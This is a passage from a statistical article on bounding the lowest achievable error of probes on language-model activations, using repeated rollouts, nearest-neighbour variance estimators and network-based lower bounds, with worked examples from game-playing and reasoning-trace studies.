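where ȳ is the mean of those labels and s² is their sample variance. The subtraction removes the part of the squared distance that comes from noise in ȳ, so the expected value is (m(x) − f(x))², the probe's squared distance from the conditional mean. Chance decides which inputs repeat, so the probe's error on them is informative about its error elsewhere. The resulting intervals are correct for any f, but they are short only if f is close to the conditional mean.

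Inputs rarely repeat in this way in natural text. Short greetings recur often, but a long prompt may never recur. Different texts almost surely produce different activations, so activations repeat only when the text does. Common inputs can still give a modest lower bound, since the variance on other inputs cannot be negative. If common inputs make up 10% of cases and their labels have an average variance of 0.2, L\* is at least 0.02.

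It is usually more practical to create repeats by collecting a second independent label for each existing text. As with pseudorandom targets, this quickly distinguishes labels generated by fair coin flips from labels fixed by a lookup table. With coin flips, ten pairs of labels would all agree only about once in a thousand tries. Ten additional labels on new texts would not help distinguish the two cases.

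Whether more data can reduce an uncertainty thus depends on which data someone can collect. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a different construction, in which all training inputs come from one region and a hidden bit determines the labels in another. One example from the second region reveals the bit, but no number of further examples from the first does. A table, by contrast, can stay hidden even when the sample covers every region evenly.

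### What bounds in each direction prove

Upper bounds on L\* are much easier to obtain, because the error of any predictor is one and a held-out set measures it. If squared errors lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − α,

$$L^* \;\le\; \mathrm{MSE}(f) \;\le\; \text{held-out error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 held-out cases and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.012. With a held-out error of 0.235, the fitted rule in the three-input example would give an upper bound of 0.247 on L\*. The true value is 0.18, so the bound is correct but loose, mostly because of the rule's excess error.

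This bound assumes nothing about how the labels depend on the inputs, so it holds for both coins and tables. It does require independent test cases from the population of interest and a predictor chosen without using them. If someone tests 100 probes on the same cases and reports the best, ln(1/α) becomes ln(100/α) and the margin grows to 0.019. The errors must also have a known limit. Devroye and colleagues point out that for unbounded targets, no estimate of even the average of Y² converges at a guaranteed rate, because rare extreme values can dominate that average.

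A lower bound on L\* has to hold for every predictor at once, including predictors that nobody has thought of. It needs one of three kinds of further information:

- **Repeats.** Several independent labels for the same input show directly how much the target varies there.
- **Smoothness.** If the conditional mean changes little between nearby inputs, neighbours can stand in for repeats.
- **A known mechanism.** If a labeller is known to flip 5% of labels at random, L\* for the recorded labels is at least the 0.0475 calculated earlier, however predictable the original labels were. If the target is a language model's next sampled word, the model's output probabilities give its variance exactly.

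Bounds in the two directions support different claims about richer families of predictors:

| Evidence | Claim about richer families |
|---|---|
| A richer predictor g has lower error than f | Richer families can improve on f, by at least MSE(f) − MSE(g) |
| A richer predictor g has no lower error than f | None about other families, or about the best member of g's own family |
| A lower bound on L\* | No family, however rich, can improve on f by more than MSE(f) minus the bound |

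One label per input can sometimes give a more limited lower bound, which applies only to the best member of one stated family. Müller and colleagues obtain this bound from training error. The lowest training error in a family is, on average, no higher than the true error of the family's best member, because that member is among the candidates. If the lowest squared error on 10,000 training examples is 0.15, and errors lie between 0 and 1, then with 95% confidence no member of the family has a true error below 0.14. This requires the optimiser to have found the actual minimum, since a poorly trained probe has a higher training error and would make the bound too high.

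With such a bound, a researcher can show that a linear probe is close to the best linear probe, or that every linear probe is inadequate for some purpose. The bound becomes useless when the model family can fit the training labels perfectly, because the lowest training error is then zero. Müller and colleagues prove that no other assumption-free method does better for a family that can perfectly fit far more than n² examples, where n is the number of labels. With 1,000 labels, this result applies to any network that can memorise many millions of examples.

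Between n and n², whether a positive lower bound is possible depends on the family of functions. Functions with a limited number of distinct output values allow one almost up to n², by the same pair counting as before, but linear functions do not. For a real-valued target, 4,096 Gaussian activations and 100 labels, a valid 95% lower bound on the error of the best linear probe is positive at most 13% of the time, whatever the true error is.

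## Estimating the lowest achievable error from repeated draws

Drawing the target more than once for the same input allows a direct estimate of L\*, without assuming anything about how the target depends on the input. Language models suit this well because a rollout can restart from exactly the same text any number of times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) contrasts language models with people, who cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, and with medical treatments, which cannot be undone.

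### Averaging the variance within each input

The procedure involves two sample sizes, the number of inputs n and the number of draws per input K:

1. Sample n inputs at random from the population on which the probe has to work.
2. Draw the target K times for each input, independently, with K at least 2.
3. Calculate the sample variance of the K draws for each input, and average the n results.

In symbols,

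$$\hat L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2, \qquad s_i^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(Y_{ij}-\bar Y_i)^2 .$$

This estimate is unbiased. To see why, fix one input, with conditional mean m and variance v. Expanding the squares gives

$$\sum_j (Y_j-\bar Y)^2 = \sum_j (Y_j-m)^2 - K(\bar Y-m)^2 .$$

The first sum on the right has expected value Kv. The average of K independent draws has variance v/K, so the last term has expected value v. The left side then has expected value (K − 1)v, and dividing by K − 1 gives exactly v. Averaging v over randomly sampled inputs gives L\*. This holds for any K ≥ 2 and any target with finite variance.

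With two draws, the sample variance is half the squared difference, (Y₁ − Y₂)²/2. For a target of 0 or 1, this is one half if the draws disagree and zero if they agree, so the estimate of L\* is half the rate of disagreement. With K draws, of which a share p̂ are successes, the sample variance is

$$s^2 = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p).$$

Without the factor K/(K − 1), the estimate would be too low on average, by half at K = 2 and by a sixteenth at K = 16.

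In the earlier three-input example, L\* is 0.18, so two draws disagree 36% of the time. A thousand inputs with two draws each would give about 360 disagreements, and the estimate of L\* would have a standard error of 0.0076. A version of Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound on L\* for any distribution of inputs and labels. Since each half squared difference lies between 0 and 1/2, the bound is the estimate minus ½√(ln(20)/(2n)). Here that margin is 0.019, so the bound is about 0.16.

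Wang splits the variance of a benchmark score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to the model giving different answers to the same question. The second part is L\* for a predictor that reads only the question, so researchers who have run a benchmark with several sampled answers per question already have the data to estimate it.

### Estimating the excess error from two draws

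Two draws also give the excess error of a probe f without a separate estimate of L\*. Given the input, the errors Y₁ − f(X) and Y₂ − f(X) are independent, and each has mean m(X) − f(X). The expected product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y_1-f(X))(Y_2-f(X))] = \mathbb{E}[(m(X)-f(X))^2].$$

Squaring a single error would add the variance v, because the same noise would appear in both factors.

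The product is closely related to subtraction. For any two draws,

$$(Y_1-f)(Y_2-f) = \frac{(Y_1-f)^2+(Y_2-f)^2}{2} - \frac{(Y_1-Y_2)^2}{2}.$$

The right side is the probe's squared error minus the estimate of L\*, both computed from the same two draws. The product formula therefore gives the same number as subtraction on shared data. It is an improvement only over subtraction on separate data, where the two sampling errors do not cancel.

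The fitted rule in the example has an excess error of 0.055, and two draws on each of 1,000 inputs estimate it with a standard error of 0.0076. If the same 2,000 draws were split into 1,000 single labels to measure the probe's error and 500 pairs on other inputs to measure L\*, the standard error would be 0.013, almost a quarter of the excess error. The advantage of drawing twice on every input mostly disappears if 10,000 single labels already exist, because the probe's error then contributes hardly any noise.

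Individual products can be negative, and their average can be too if the probe is close to the conditional mean. Replacing negative products with zero would bias the result upwards. The formula also requires that neither draw was used to train the probe, since otherwise the product is too small on average.

With more than two draws, the average product over all pairs is (Ȳ − f)² − s²/K, which Lee and Barber apply to inputs that repeat by chance. Comparing two probes does not require repeated draws, because L\* is the same for both and the difference between their squared errors on the same labels equals, on average, the difference between their excess errors.

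### Dividing a budget between inputs and draws

If the n sample variances are independent, the standard error of the estimate is the standard deviation of those variances divided by √n. If they are not independent because several inputs come from one problem, such as prefixes of the same solution, the researcher can resample whole problems, as Subhnil and colleagues do for their intervals.

With a budget of T draws in total, n is T/K, and more draws per input mean fewer inputs. Let μ₄ be the average fourth power of the deviation Y − m at a given input. The standard formula for the variance of a sample variance is

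$$\mathrm{Var}(s^2\mid X) = \frac{\mu_4-v^2}{K}+\frac{2v^2}{K(K-1)} .$$

Adding the variation of v between inputs and multiplying by K/T gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat L) = \frac{1}{T}\left[K\,\mathrm{Var}(v(X)) + \mathbb{E}[\mu_4-v^2] + \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]}{K-1}\right].$$

If the noise is the same at every input, the first term is zero and the expression always falls as K grows. The best design would then put all the draws on a single input, because estimating the mean of each additional input uses up one draw's worth of information. For Gaussian noise, two draws per input give a standard error √2 times as large as this extreme design. But a researcher would have to know beforehand that the noise was constant, and a lower bound that relied on this would no longer be free of assumptions.

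If the noise varies, the first term penalizes large K, since a few inputs may not be representative. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$K^{*} = 1+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(v(X))}} .$$

E[v²] is never smaller than Var(v), so K\* is at least 1 + √2, or about 2.4. It comes close to that minimum when most inputs always give the same outcome and a few have two equally likely outcomes. If 10% of inputs have a variance of 0.25 and the rest have none, K\* is 2.5. In the three-input example, where the variances are 0.21, 0.09 and 0.24, K\* is 5.2.

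The same reasoning applies to the excess error, except that the variation of (m − f)² between inputs replaces the variation of v. For the fitted rule, (m − f)² is nearly constant (0.0625, 0.04 and 0.0625), so the best number of draws is higher, about 27. The table gives standard errors for 10,000 draws.

| Draws per input | Inputs | Standard error for L\* | Standard error for excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
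| 2 | 5,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0025 |
| 16 | 625 | 0.0033 | 0.0022 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.0050 | 0.0022 |

Both columns are fairly flat, so 4 or 5 draws per input is a reasonable default when nobody knows how the noise varies. More draws per input make sense if inputs take a lot of compute to produce, for example if the model must first write a long partial solution for each one. A pilot run with four draws per input can estimate E[v²]. For each input, half the squared difference between the first two draws, multiplied by the same quantity for the last two, has expected value v² because the two pairs are independent.

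The number of draws must not depend on their outcomes. Suppose a researcher draws twice, draws twice more if both attempts fail, and estimates the variance from all the draws. For a problem with a success rate of one half, the true variance is 0.25, but the estimates average 0.30. Reinforcement-learning software may use similar rules. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives every problem 8 rollouts, then distributes the rest to maximise the chance of finding correct solutions. This is sensible for training but makes the pooled variance unreliable. The first 8 rollouts still give an unbiased estimate, since every problem gets them regardless of the outcome.

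### Which probes the bound applies to

Rollouts from a partial text estimate L\* given that text. L\* given the activations is never lower, so a lower bound from these rollouts also applies to any probe on the activations, whatever its layer, pooling method or function family. One set of rollouts is therefore enough for all probes that read the same prefix. The product formula measures a probe's distance from the conditional mean given the text. If the activations lose relevant information, this distance includes the loss, and a better probe on the same activations could remove only part of the distance.

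A probe that reads later text can have an error below the bound for the shorter text. Suppose a partial solution has a 0.5 chance of success, and the next paragraph will raise the chance to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1, each half the time. L\* is 0.25 before that paragraph and 0.09 after it, so a probe that reads the paragraph can have an error as low as 0.09.

It can be hard to tell from a probe's description whether it uses later text. Subhnil and colleagues train several probes that output a prediction at every step of a reasoning trace, the reasoning a model writes in one attempt at a problem. Their confidence probe has a causal mask, so its prediction at a step uses only the activations up to that step, and rollouts from that step would bound its error. Their value probe predicts the success rate at each step, but its attention is bidirectional. Its prediction at step 5 can use the activations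 at step 20, so rollouts from step 5 do not bound its error.

### Conditions on the draws

The draws must be independent given the input, and each must come from the same distribution as the labels used to score the probe. Overestimating L\* is worse than underestimating it, because a lower bound based on an overestimate may be false, while an underestimate only makes the probe seem to have more room for improvement.

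| Problem | Example | Estimate of L\* |
|---|---|---|
| Draws for one input are positively correlated | Shared random seed, cached answers | Too low |
| Draws for one input are negatively correlated | A sampler that avoids repeating itself | Too high |
| The sampling settings differ | Another temperature or token limit | Too low or too high |
| The target differs | Single rollouts, for a probe scored on averages of ten | Too high, by a factor of ten |
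| The draws vary something the probe can see | A new wording of the problem for each draw | Too high, or unchanged |
| The draws fix something the probe cannot see | One annotator labels the item every time | Too low, or unchanged |
| The inputs come from another population | Only problems that the model failed | Too low or too high |

If any two draws for an input have correlation ρ, the sample variance averages (1 − ρ)v for every K, so extra draws do not remove the bias. They also add little information about the success rate. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) shows that any number of rollouts with pairwise correlation ρ are as informative as at most 1/ρ independent ones, or ten when ρ is 0.1. Only correlation between draws with the input held fixed matters for estimating L\*. Rollouts of the same problem will also look correlated across a whole dataset because some problems are easier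 than others, but that correlation is harmless.

Sampling settings can bias the estimate in either direction because they change the success rate as well as the spread. Wang points out that lowering the temperature changes the average score, unlike averaging over more samples. For example, if a lower temperature raises a success rate from 0.6 to 0.9, the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 increases the variance from 0.09 to 0.24.

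An annotator who labels the same item twice may agree with themselves far more often than with a colleague, so draws for a reward model have to come from several annotators per item.

### Value baselines in GameSmith

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models by having them play two-player games against copies of themselves. The return is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Before each update, the training algorithm subtracts a baseline from the return. This baseline is a prediction of the return that does not depend on the player's moves. Under an assumption stated in the paper, the updates are least noisy when the baseline is the expected return for that game and seat (first or second player). The baseline is therefore a predictor that takes the game and seat as input and is judged by squared error.

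To measure how good their baselines were, Li and colleagues froze a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at steps 40 and 120 of training and had it play 535 and 1,500 more games. The model played each sampled game at least five times, so they could calculate the variance of returns within each combination of game and seat. The pooled variance was 0.95 at step 40 and 0.92 at step 120. Subtracting it from a baseline's mean squared error gives the baseline's excess error. At step 120, the results were:

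| Baseline | Mean squared error | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Average return of the other plays of that game | 1.16 | 0.240 |
| Linear model of the game's rules and size, and the seat | 1.05 | 0.129 |
| Weighted average of the two | 1.02 | 0.096 |

The raw errors differ by at most 14%, but the first baseline's excess error is 2.5 times the third's. The first baseline also provides a check on the method. It averages four independent returns, so in theory its excess error should be a quarter of the variance, or 0.23 at step 120 and 0.24 at step 40. The measured values were 0.240 and 0.233.

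Li and colleagues also compared baselines through paired differences on the same games. The combined baseline's excess error was 0.143 lower than that of the average return (95% interval 0.129 to 0.157). This interval is less than half as wide as the one for the combined baseline's own excess error (0.065 to 0.127), because the noise that both baselines share cancels in the difference.

The variance of 0.92 applies only to predictors that are not given the game's encoding, which is Li and colleagues' term for the marks and coordinates used to write out the board. The encoding changes with every play and affects how well the model plays, though not the rules. During training, Li and colleagues estimated that expected returns varied between encodings of the same game with a variance of about 0.5. If that figure held for the frozen models, L\* for a predictor that was also given the encoding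 would be nearer 0.4 than 0.9. A probe on the model's activations would have access to the encoding, because it is part of the text.

### Reasoning traces labelled with rollouts

Subhnil and colleagues used rollouts to find where incorrect reasoning traces went wrong. They ran 4 to 16 rollouts at about every second step and recorded the share that reached the right answer. The failing step is the first one from which this share stays at or below 0.1. A probe trained to find the failing step in traces from the 4-billion-parameter model came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a rule that used only the length of the trace.

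The activations may contain little information about the failing step, or the labels may be too noisy for any probe to do much better. Subhnil and colleagues think label noise is the larger problem, and write that the highest score any predictor could reach is unknown. Two sets of rollouts both covered 815 traces that had a failing step in the smaller set, and 84 of these fell into a different category in the larger set. But the larger set used twice as many rollouts per step, so the two results for a trace are not two draws of the same label.

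Measuring the best possible score would require repeating the whole labelling with new rollouts and the same rules. Suppose the best prediction for a trace falls within two steps of the label with probability h. Two independent labels both fall that close with probability h², and they are then at most four steps apart. So the share of label pairs within four steps is at least the average of h², which is at least the square of the average of h. If 49% of pairs were that close, no predictor could score above 70% on those traces, even if it read the complete trace. If nearly all pairs were that close, label noise would be a poor explanation for the probe's 46.3%.

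Subhnil and colleagues prove a result about a different target, the best reachable value, which is the highest success probability at the current step or any later step of the trace. A function of the text so far can give this value exactly only if the value has zero variance given that text. The variance can be zero even when the outcome is uncertain. For example, if the success probability is certain to stay at 0.5 at every step until the model writes its answer, the outcome is a coin flip, but the best reachable value is certain to be 0.5. Subhnil and colleagues do not measure the variance or use the result to explain their probes' weak performance.

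Measuring it would require repeated draws at two levels. The model would have to write at least two continuations of each partial trace that end in a wrong answer, and each continuation would need its own rollouts at many later steps. With two continuations, 20 later steps and 16 rollouts per step, each partial trace would need 640 rollouts. Sampling noise would also make the two measured maxima differ even when the true maxima were equal, so the raw half squared difference would generally be too high.

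The ordinary target, whether a trace ends in the right answer, is much easier. Subhnil and colleagues sampled at least four complete traces for each of their 35,854 problems. Those are independent draws given the problem, so they already determine L\* for any probe that reads only the problem, with a standard error below 0.001. The existing rollouts are less suitable for later steps, for three reasons:

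- **A greedy rollout.** One rollout in each set always takes the most likely next word, so it is not a random draw. With a success rate of 0.3, eight rollouts and a greedy rollout that fails, the sample variance averages 0.195 when the true variance is 0.21. Leaving out the greedy rollout removes the bias.
- **A shorter limit.** Rollouts stop after 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could run to about 16,000. A rollout from an early step may run out of room where the original attempt would have succeeded.
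- **Selected traces.** Only incorrect traces have rollouts, so the starting points are worse than those on which a correctness probe has to work.

A suitable study would take traces regardless of outcome, choose steps at random and run about five rollouts from each under the original settings.

### The same calculation in simulation and neuroscience

Engineers and epidemiologists use the same decomposition to find out which inputs of a computer simulation matter. The Sobol' index of a group of inputs is the share of the output's variance that those inputs explain:

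$$S = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = 1-\frac{L^*}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

This is the highest possible R² for a predictor that sees only those inputs. The remainder, L\*/Var(Y), is the total effect of all the other inputs.

*Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reviews the pick-freeze method, a common way to estimate the index. The analyst freezes the inputs of interest, draws the others twice and runs the simulation both times. The covariance of the two outputs is the variance of the conditional mean. The two-draw product gives the same quantity when f is the overall mean of Y. Dividing this covariance by Var(Y) gives the correlation between two draws across random inputs, which equals the highest possible R². In the three-input example, two rollouts from the same input have a correlation of 0.25.

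Zhang and Chen warn that calculating the covariance as E[Y₁Y₂] − E[Y₁]E[Y₂] works poorly when the index is small, because the two terms are then nearly equal. The same applies to probes, so it is safer to subtract the prediction from each draw before multiplying than to expand the product and estimate its terms separately.

A more obvious method is to average K runs for each input and take the variance of the averages. But each average still contains noise, so the result is too high by L\*/K on average. K has to grow with the budget T to make this bias small, and the mean squared error then shrinks only like T^(−2/3) instead of 1/T. *Efficient Nested Simulation for Estimating the Variance of a Conditional Expectation* (Sun, Apley and Staum, 2011) removes the bias by subtracting an estimate of the noise. As Zhang and Chen explain, this correction restores the faster rate with a number of runs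 per input that stays bounded as the budget grows.

Like language models, some simulations give random outputs even when all their inputs are fixed. For such simulations, Kouye and Mazo (2022), in *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators to balance the trade-off*, give the bias from treating averages of a few runs as exact. The estimated Sobol' index shrinks by the factor signal/(signal + noise/K), where signal is the variance of the conditional mean, noise is the average variance around it, and K is the number of runs averaged. The same bias arises when researchers score a probe against averages of rollouts. In the three-input example, with a signal of 0.06 and noise of 0.18, even a perfect probe would explain only 84% of the variance in averages of 16 rollouts.

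Neuroscientists call the corresponding limit a noise ceiling. They present the same image or sound several times and record a neuron's response each time. The variance between repeats of one stimulus is noise, which no model of the stimulus can predict. If single responses have a total variance of 10, of which 6 is noise, the ceiling on R² is 0.4, and a model with an R² of 0.3 explains three quarters of the explainable variance. Averaging six repeats reduces the noise variance to 1 and raises the ceiling to 0.8. Some researchers report the ceiling as a correlation, which is the square root of the R² ceiling.

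Repeats in an experiment on a living brain are never exact, because neurons adapt to a familiar stimulus and the animal's alertness changes during the session. Changes in alertness count as noise when the model's only input is the stimulus. A model that also receives the animal's pupil size or the activity of neighbouring neurons can predict some of that variation and exceed the ceiling. Similarly, a probe that reads later text can have an error below the bound for the shorter text.

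## Estimating the lowest achievable error when nothing can be redrawn

Often nobody can draw the target a second time. A user rated a response once and left, a company retired the model that produced the rollouts, or a dataset kept only one annotator's verdict per item. The usual substitute for a repeat is the most similar other input in the dataset. Write v(x) for the variance of Y at input x. For two inputs x and x′ with independent labels Y and Y′,

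$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(Y-Y')^2}{2}\right] = \frac{v(x)+v(x')}{2} + \frac{(m(x)-m(x'))^2}{2}.$$

The last term is zero for a true repeat, but for a neighbour it includes a difference between two conditional means in the noise estimate.

### Matched neighbours

One input can be the nearest neighbour of many others, and its label would then count many times. In 2003, Devroye and colleagues avoided this by giving each input i a partner j(i) so that every input serves as a partner exactly once. Their matching algorithm keeps the total squared distance within four times the total for true nearest neighbours. The estimate is half the mean squared difference between partners' labels:

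$$\hat L = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-Y_{j(i)})^2 .$$

The proof splits this into three averages over the dataset:

1. The average of Y_i² − m(X_i)² has expected value L\*, and its error shrinks like 1/√n.
2. Half the average of (m(X_i) − m(X_{j(i)}))² is the bias from using neighbours instead of repeats.
3. The average of m(X_i)m(X_{j(i)}) − Y_iY_{j(i)} has expected value zero, because different inputs have independent labels. Each input appears in only two of these products, so this average also shrinks like 1/√n.

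Devroye and colleagues bound the second part, the bias, by assuming that m is Lipschitz, meaning that m(x) and m(x′) differ by at most a constant K times the distance between x and x′. The bias is then at most K²/2 times the average squared distance between partners. If n points fill a d-dimensional region, there is about 1/n of the volume per point, so neighbours are about n^(−1/d) apart. For bounded labels and at least three dimensions, the expected error of the estimate is at most a constant times the larger of n^(−1/2) and n^(−2/d). The second term is larger in five or more dimensions.

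Under the same condition, the train-and-test method converges like n^(−2/(d+2)), which is slower than the matched method for three or more dimensions. The matched method does better because it can use only the closest neighbours. A single neighbour's label is a poor prediction, but the noise cancels over the whole dataset. A predictor has to remove the noise at each input by averaging many labels around it, so it has to use distant neighbours too.

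Devroye, Györfi and colleagues (2018), in *A nearest neighbor estimate of the residual variance*, found a better way to control random error. They split the data into two halves of n cases and multiply each label in one half by the label of the nearest input in the other half. The average product estimates E[m(X)²], and subtracting it from the average of Y² gives an estimate of L\*. If the inputs have a density and the labels lie between −B and B, the variance of the average product is at most 9B⁴/n in any dimension. For 0/1 labels and halves of 10,000 cases, the standard error of the average product is at most 0.03. The average product also has a normal limit distribution, whose variance does not depend on how smooth m is.

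The bias still shrinks only like n^(−2/d), even if m is Lipschitz and the density stays away from zero. The 2018 paper calls such a dependence on dimension inevitable without stronger assumptions. In high dimensions the method can therefore give a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number. Unlike the bias of the matched estimate, which is never negative, its bias can have either sign, because inputs in the middle of the data serve as neighbours more often than inputs at the edge.

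### Older estimators for inputs on a line

Statisticians first used this idea for inputs with a natural order, such as times. Brown and Levine (2007), in *Variance Estimation in Nonparametric Regression via the Difference Sequence Method*, trace it to von Neumann and Rice, who estimated the noise variance as half the average squared difference between successive labels. Later estimators by Gasser, Sroka and Jennen-Steinmetz and by Hall, Kay and Titterington combine three successive labels. In each estimator, the weights on the labels sum to zero, which cancels a constant mean, and their squares sum to one, which preserves the noise variance.

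With three labels, one weight is free. Gasser and colleagues choose it to cancel straight-line trends as well as constants, while Hall and colleagues choose it to minimise the variance of the estimate. The table uses the variance formulas in *Optimal-k difference sequence in nonparametric regression* (Dai, Tong and Tong, 2022) for Gaussian noise with constant variance σ². If the mean were known exactly, the last column would be 2.

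| Estimator | Weights | Trend it cancels | Variance, in units of σ⁴/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 0.707, −0.707 | Constant | 3.0 |
| Hall and colleagues | 0.809, −0.5, −0.309 | Constant | 2.5 |
| Gasser and colleagues | 0.408, −0.816, 0.408 | Straight line | 3.9 |

For longer sequences, Dai and colleagues construct a family of methods that compromise between the last two approaches. Cancelling trends matters most when the sample is small and the mean changes quickly.

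Activations have no natural order, but one can sort held-out cases by the probe's score and apply Rice's formula to their labels. This estimates the lowest error of any predictor that uses only the score. Subtracting it from the probe's error shows how much recalibration (replacing each score with the average label at that score) could reduce that error. In the three-input example, the fitted rule gives each input a different score, so recalibration could remove its whole excess error of 0.055. With thousands of activations, many inputs share nearly the same score, and recalibration cannot use the other differences between them.

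### The cost of dimension

To halve a bias bound proportional to n^(−2/d), a researcher needs 2^(d/2) times as much data.

| Dimensions | Data needed to halve the bias bound |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4 times |
| 10 | 32 times |
| 20 | 1,024 times |
| 64 | 4.3 billion times |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 times, or about 3 × 10^616 |

Quadrupling the data also halves ordinary sampling error, so in up to four dimensions, reducing the bias takes no more data than reducing the sampling error. At 4,096 dimensions, more data does not help reduce the bias.

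This happens because inputs in such spaces have almost no near neighbours. Suppose that 4,096 activations are independent standard Gaussians. The nearest of 10,000 other inputs is only about 4% closer than a typical one. If m is linear, the estimate counts at least 93% of the variance of m as noise. It pairs inputs almost at random, and half the mean squared difference in Y between random pairs is Var(Y), the error from always guessing the mean.

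Real activations are unlikely to be this bad. They usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and they may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. The dimension enters the proof only through the distances between neighbours, so on such a surface the estimate should converge at the rate for the lower dimension. Those distances are easy to measure. If a tenfold larger sample reduces the average squared distance by 37%, the data behave as if they had about ten dimensions, whereas in 4,096 dimensions the reduction would be about 0.1%. Even when neighbours are close, m could change quickly between them, and without an assumption that limits this, such as the Lipschitz condition, the slow-rate theorem applies.

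### An upward bias that hides room for improvement

The matched estimate is on average at least L\* for every distribution, so subtracting it from a probe's error tends to underestimate the room for improvement. Suppose a sample contains one case at each value in the three-input example. Every case then has a partner with a different conditional mean. These means differ by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, so the bias is 0.09 and the estimate averages 0.27. The fitted rule's error of 0.235 is below that average, so the rule would look impossible to improve even though L\* is 0.18.

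A result like this is recognizably wrong, because L\* cannot exceed the error of any predictor. An estimate well above the probe's own error shows that the neighbours are too far apart. The bias could also easily produce an estimate just below the probe's error, which is more dangerous because it looks like evidence that the probe is nearly optimal.

Because its bias is upward, the matched estimate is an upper bound on L\*, as is the error of a richer predictor. If the matched estimate is below the probe's error by more than sampling noise can explain, the probe has room for improvement, even if nobody has yet trained a better one. This conclusion needs no smoothness assumption.

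To turn this estimate into a lower bound, a researcher has to know the Lipschitz constant K. The researcher subtracts K²/2 times the average squared distance between partners, which is at least as large as the bias, and then subtracts a further margin for sampling noise. If the average squared distance is 0.8 and K is 0.5, the first subtraction is 0.1. The researcher cannot determine K from the labels, because for any K of at least one divided by the shortest distance between two inputs with opposite yes-or-no labels, some function with that Lipschitz constant fits every label exactly, and the sample is compatible with an L\* of zero.

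### Projecting activations to fewer dimensions

Reducing the activations to a few dimensions first, for instance with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, brings neighbours closer but changes the quantity being estimated. By the same decomposition as for text and activations, L\* for the projection equals L\* for the full activations plus the variation in the conditional mean that the projection discards. This discarded variation and the bias from distant neighbours both raise the estimate, so the room for improvement can look smaller than it is. As with coarse grouping, even a perfect estimate for the projection gives no lower bound on the error of a probe that reads all the activations. For the parity of two bits, keeping only one of the bits raises L\* from 0 to 0.25.

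Choosing directions one at a time can also go wrong. Devroye and colleagues give an example in which Y is a weighted sum of three correlated Gaussian features. Used alone, the features have an L\* of 0.69, 0.59 and 0.19. The first two are the worst individually but form the best pair, with an L\* of 0.04. The worst pair is the second and third, at 0.16, even though they are the best two individually.

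Stretching or rotating the activations loses no information, so it leaves L\* unchanged. But stretching changes which inputs are neighbours, which changes the estimate. The matched estimate is on average too high for every fixed choice of representation, so the lowest estimate is the closest to L\*, apart from sampling noise. A researcher who tries many projections and scalings has to choose among them on separate data, because otherwise the lowest estimate may be low by luck.

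The 2018 paper also describes a test of whether dropping a feature raises L\*. The test estimates E[m(X)²] with and without the feature, using a separate sample for each. A difference above a threshold is taken as evidence that L\* rises. The threshold has to allow for a bias of order n^(−2/d), so in high dimensions the test would detect only a large increase.

### Lower bounds from fitted networks

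Another approach gets a lower bound by taking a neural network's training error and subtracting an allowance for anything the network might have missed. *Lower Bounds for the Minimum Mean-Square Error via Neural Network-based Estimation* (Diaz, Kairouz and Sankar, 2021) derives such a bound for networks with one hidden layer of k units. The bound depends on the Barron constant C of the conditional mean, which measures how quickly that function oscillates. C is the sum of the frequencies in the function's Fourier transform, weighted by their strength and by the size of the region that contains the inputs.

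Barron proved that some network with k hidden units has a mean squared distance of at most 4C²/k from the conditional mean. The lowest training error in the family is unlikely to be far above this network's true error, as in the earlier bound from training error.

For labels between −1 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L^* \ge \text{lowest training error} - 2(1+C)^2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{4C^2}{k} - \frac{8C}{\sqrt{k}} .$$

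The first subtraction accounts for sampling and the other two for approximation. With C = 1, 100 hidden units, 10,000 labels and 95% confidence, the three subtractions are 0.20, 0.04 and 0.80. They add up to 1.04, which is more than the highest possible L\* on this scale, 1, so the bound gives no information about L\*.

The largest of the three terms is unnecessary. It bounds the average product of Y − m(X) and a function of X, and that average is exactly zero, as in the derivation of the excess error. Without this term, the total is 0.24, or 0.06 if the labels are 0 and 1.

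Even the improved bound fails for a typical probing dataset, because small networks can memorise it. If each input has 4,096 activations and the inputs are in general position, a flat surface can pass through any 4,096 of them and miss all the others. Two steep hidden units can together switch on in a thin slab around that surface and stay off elsewhere. Among 10,000 yes-or-no labels, the rarer answer covers at most 5,000 inputs, so two slabs are enough. A network with four hidden units can therefore fit every label, which makes the lowest training error zero. Diaz and colleagues note the same problem for large k.

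Welfert, Stromberg and colleagues (2025) study a privacy problem in *Lower Bounds on the MMSE of Adversarially Inferring Sensitive Features*. A healthcare company wants to publish noisy patient data and guarantee that nobody can infer a genetic risk from the data, so it needs a lower bound on the error of every possible predictor.

Their bound is simpler:

$$L^* \ge \text{lowest training error} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} - \mathbb{E}[(m(X)-f_F(X))^2].$$

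The first two terms on the right are the bound given earlier, from training error, for the best member of a family. The last term is the approximation error, the mean squared distance from that member to the conditional mean. So the method turns a bound for one family into a bound for all predictors, but it requires an upper bound on the approximation error.

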